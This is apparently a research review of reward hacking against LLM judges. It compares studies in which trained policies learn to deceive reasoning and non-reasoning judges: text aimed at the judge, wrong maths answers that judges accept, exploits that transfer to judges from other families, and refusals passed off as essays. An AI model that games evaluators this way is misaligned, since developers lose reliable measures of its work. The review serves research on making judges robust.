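Even the 39.1% on hard prompts is suspiciously high for a model of this size, since a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 8.2%. Without the style correction, the policy trained on pairs scored 99.2% on creative writing and 97.2% on hard prompts, above every other model in the comparison. It too had learned to include text aimed at the judge in its responses.

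Wang and colleagues had found that some policies damaged by reward hacking kept their Arena-Hard scores. The result here is worse, because the benchmark ranked policies that relied on deception alongside the strongest models of the time. However, OpenAI developed both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so the experiment doesn't show that the same responses would fool judges from other companies.

### Which features of the judge mattered

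The researchers changed one feature of the judges at a time. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the gold judge on a fixed test, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (100 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance), and how the policies trained with it turned out.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | rose, then fell |
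| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.10 | hacked in the ordinary way |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.99 | hacked in the ordinary way |
| 4B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge | 85.94 | kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge | 89.34 | kept rising |
| 8B, imitated medium reasoning | 85.99 | better than with short reasoning, worse than with long |
| 8B, imitated short reasoning | 79.88 | more severe hacking |

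Agreement with the gold judge poorly predicted whether policies would hack a judge. The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but policies still hacked it. The gold judge had written a rubric for each prompt, and these rubrics raised an untuned 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement from 41.73 to 60.90. They helped little after the judge was fine-tuned.

Imitating the gold judge's reasoning mattered more. The two reasoning judges with 4 billion parameters differed by less than one point in agreement, but only the one that had imitated the gold judge produced policies whose gold scores kept rising. Policies trained with an untuned Qwen3-4B judge, which reasoned in its own way, improved only slightly.

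Policies also did better under the gold judge when the judge that trained them reasoned at greater length. The short, medium and long versions averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens per response. Policies reached high scores from the short-reasoning judge sooner than from the medium one. But the short-reasoning judge had less training data, about 125,000 examples against 164,000 for the long one, because the researchers dropped cases where the gold judge changed its grade when it reasoned less. The smaller training set may explain some of the short-reasoning judge's weakness.

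All these comparisons measure success by the score from the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b. Once a policy can deceive that judge, a higher score may only mean that the deception works better. The comparisons therefore show what makes a policy score well with gpt-oss-120b, but not which training judge led to the most useful responses.

### Inheriting the gold judge's weaknesses

Imitation may have made the reasoning judges more accurate and also given them the gold judge's weaknesses. A policy that found one of these weaknesses in a reasoning judge could then fool the gold judge in the same way. A judge trained with GRPO alone would develop more weaknesses of its own, and a policy that exploited those would get a lower gold score. This would explain why agreement was a poor guide, but Liu and colleagues did not test it. They conclude that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning can be critical.

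A later experiment reached nearly the opposite result on reasoning. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained policies to write stories, using Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The policies learned by online DPO, in which the judge compares two fresh responses to each prompt and the policy moves towards the preferred one. Reasoning judges were more accurate than answer-only judges at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, a gold judge with 32 billion parameters rated the policies trained with answer-only judges higher.

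When the judge and policy each had 4 billion parameters, the policy's Elo rating from the gold judge peaked at 961 when trained with an answer-only judge and 803 when trained with a reasoning judge. Elo ratings rank competitors by their wins and losses. By step 460, the policy trained with the reasoning judge had fallen to 501, below the 542 of a policy whose reasoning judge had not been trained for the task. In another test, partly trained reasoning judges produced better policies than the fully trained judge, even though the fully trained judge was more accurate.

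The two studies agree more than they seem to. In the earlier study, policies also hacked judges trained with GRPO alone, which is how Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges. Their gold judge gives only a verdict, so it had no reasoning for the smaller judges to imitate. They tried having the judges imitate the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, the model their gold judge came from, but accuracy was only 64.7%, compared with 83.2% for GRPO.

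In both studies, the policies that scored highest with the gold judge were usually trained by the judges built most like it. In one study, the gold judge reasoned, and the best training judges had imitated its reasoning. In the other, the gold judge and the best training judges were all Qwen3 models fine-tuned to answer directly. This fits the idea that a training judge passes on its gold judge's weaknesses, but two studies with different tasks and training methods aren't enough to establish it.

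Raychev and colleagues are cautious about their result. Their two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as in reasoning, and the gold judge had learned from votes on Reddit stories, not from people's opinions of the policies' stories. A limited check with a different judge was inconclusive. Their main results also cover only about 460 steps, with 384 responses per step. That is at most a quarter of the responses that the policies in the earlier study had written by step 700, so the researchers could have missed a late jump like the one in that study.

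### Exploits that fool judges from other families

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether responses that fool one judge also fool judges from other developers. Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and trained on its preferences with DPO. The required answer format left little room for reasoning, which kept the model's accuracy near 20%. After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of all answers, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed the same.

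He then gave the answers to judges that had not been used in training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in the most conservative of three runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

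Averaged over the three runs, the unanimous panel's acceptance rate rose from 44% to 65%. The unseen judges were already lenient before training, as the 44% starting rate shows. But the policy also got better at fooling Llama and Gemma, even though it had no contact with either during training. Training the policy directly against the panel did not solve the problem.

The accepted answers were ordinary-looking solutions with arithmetic mistakes, not text designed to fool a judge. Exploits can therefore transfer between judges even without a reasoning judge. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, however, policies trained with non-reasoning judges got lower scores from the gold judge, so what they had learned did not fool it. Whether an exploit transfers seems to depend on which weaknesses the two judges share, as the research on correlated errors would suggest.

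### Reasoning that a response can steer

A judge's written reasoning can also give a response more opportunity to influence the verdict. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studied models that check whether a solution to a mathematics problem matches the known answer. In its tests, simple manipulations easily fooled every checker that wrote out its reasoning, while checkers that gave a direct verdict were much more resistant. A policy trained with a direct-verdict checker showed no reward hacking.

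Fine-tuning a reasoning checker for accuracy did not protect it from being gamed. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned one with 1.5 billion parameters, which raised its precision and recall on a fixed test. But the policy trained with it averaged 55.6% on mathematics benchmarks at its best checkpoint, compared with 57.3% for a policy trained with the same checker before fine-tuning. These checkers were small, and their task was to compare two answers, so a larger judge of open-ended writing might gain more from reasoning.

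Zhou found that the order of a judge's reasoning can matter more than whether it reasons. Asking the judge to work out the problem again before giving a verdict still let 71.9% of wrong answers through. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's, the rate dropped to 1.2%, even though the policy's answer was still in view. If the judge's answer really is independent, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, so

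share of wrong answers accepted ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy

The judge's own error rate, about 7%, should have been the limit. The 71.9% is ten times that, which shows that the policy's answer had influenced the judge's supposedly fresh calculation. When the commit-first judge provided the training reward, the share of wrong answers accepted stayed at zero.

This method needs a question with one answer that a program can compare. An essay has no such answer, so the method can't directly fix the judges that Liu and colleagues studied. But a developer could have the judge decide what a good response must do, including whether the request justifies a refusal, before it reads the policy's response. None of these studies tested that, and text aimed at the judge might still change how it applies those requirements.

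### The compute a reasoning judge needs

In the main experiment, the policy ran on four machines with eight A100 processors each, and the reasoning judge ran on another four. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or about 7,680 processor-hours, half of them for the judge.

Training the reasoning judge takes less compute than running it. Based on the reported times, the imitation stage took roughly 160 to 240 processor-hours and the GRPO stage another 640 to 1,280. A non-reasoning judge took about 80 to 160. These figures exclude the compute for the gold judge, which reasoned at length about every training example.

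When the judge compares pairs, each response's reward is the share of the other seven responses in its group that it beats. Training this way took roughly six times as long as training with single grades on the same hardware. At that rate, 1,200 steps would take about 720 hours, or 30 days, and the researchers did not attempt larger experiments. The reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on 94.8% of pairs, compared with 90.0% for the non-reasoning judge, but the policy it trained still learned to deceive.

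### A higher cost or a more general exploit

The late jump in the gold score suggests that reasoning made the judge take more compute to game. If the jump marks when the policy found its method, finding it took at least 700 steps, or about 4,500 processor-hours for the policy and judge together. Training against the short-reasoning judge led to hacking sooner, which also supports this interpretation.

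But the delay may depend on the policy as much as on the judge. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* tested a judge that had deliberately been given a loophole: it accepted every answer of a certain kind. A policy prepared beforehand to produce such answers exploited the loophole from step 150, after about 300 of those answers had earned a reward. An unprepared policy produced only five such answers in 76,800 attempts and never exploited the loophole during the run. A reasoning judge could therefore have a serious weakness from the start and look safe until the policy happens to find it.

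In the Meta and Yale experiment, the policies built on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B performed worse than the Llama policy, and the researchers suspect that differences between the starting models also mattered there. Another model might find the method much sooner. If deceptive responses from one run ended up in the data used to train a later policy, that policy could start with the method already learned and skip most of the training needed to discover it.

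The evidence that the policy learned a more general exploit is stronger. The exploit worked on the training judge, a much larger gold judge and GPT-4.1, and it still worked after several rewrites of the gold judge's instructions. Reasoning may have contributed by making simpler tricks fail, leaving only methods that also work on stronger judges. But the smaller judges were also trained to imitate the gold judge, so they may share its weaknesses, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. It would help to test the policy on a gold judge from another developer that wasn't used to train the smaller judges.

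The two readings are compatible, since a judge can take longer to game and still train the policy to use a method that works more widely. The second effect may matter more to a developer. When a policy hacks a non-reasoning judge, a falling gold score warns the developer, who can return to an earlier checkpoint. With the reasoning judge, the gold score would have led the developer to choose one of the most deceptive checkpoints. The slower gains before step 700 may have been real improvements, but this is unknown because Liu and colleagues base their account of the deception on responses from late in training. Reading a sample of responses whenever the gold score suddenly jumped would have exposed this policy, because a refusal is plainly not the essay the user asked for.
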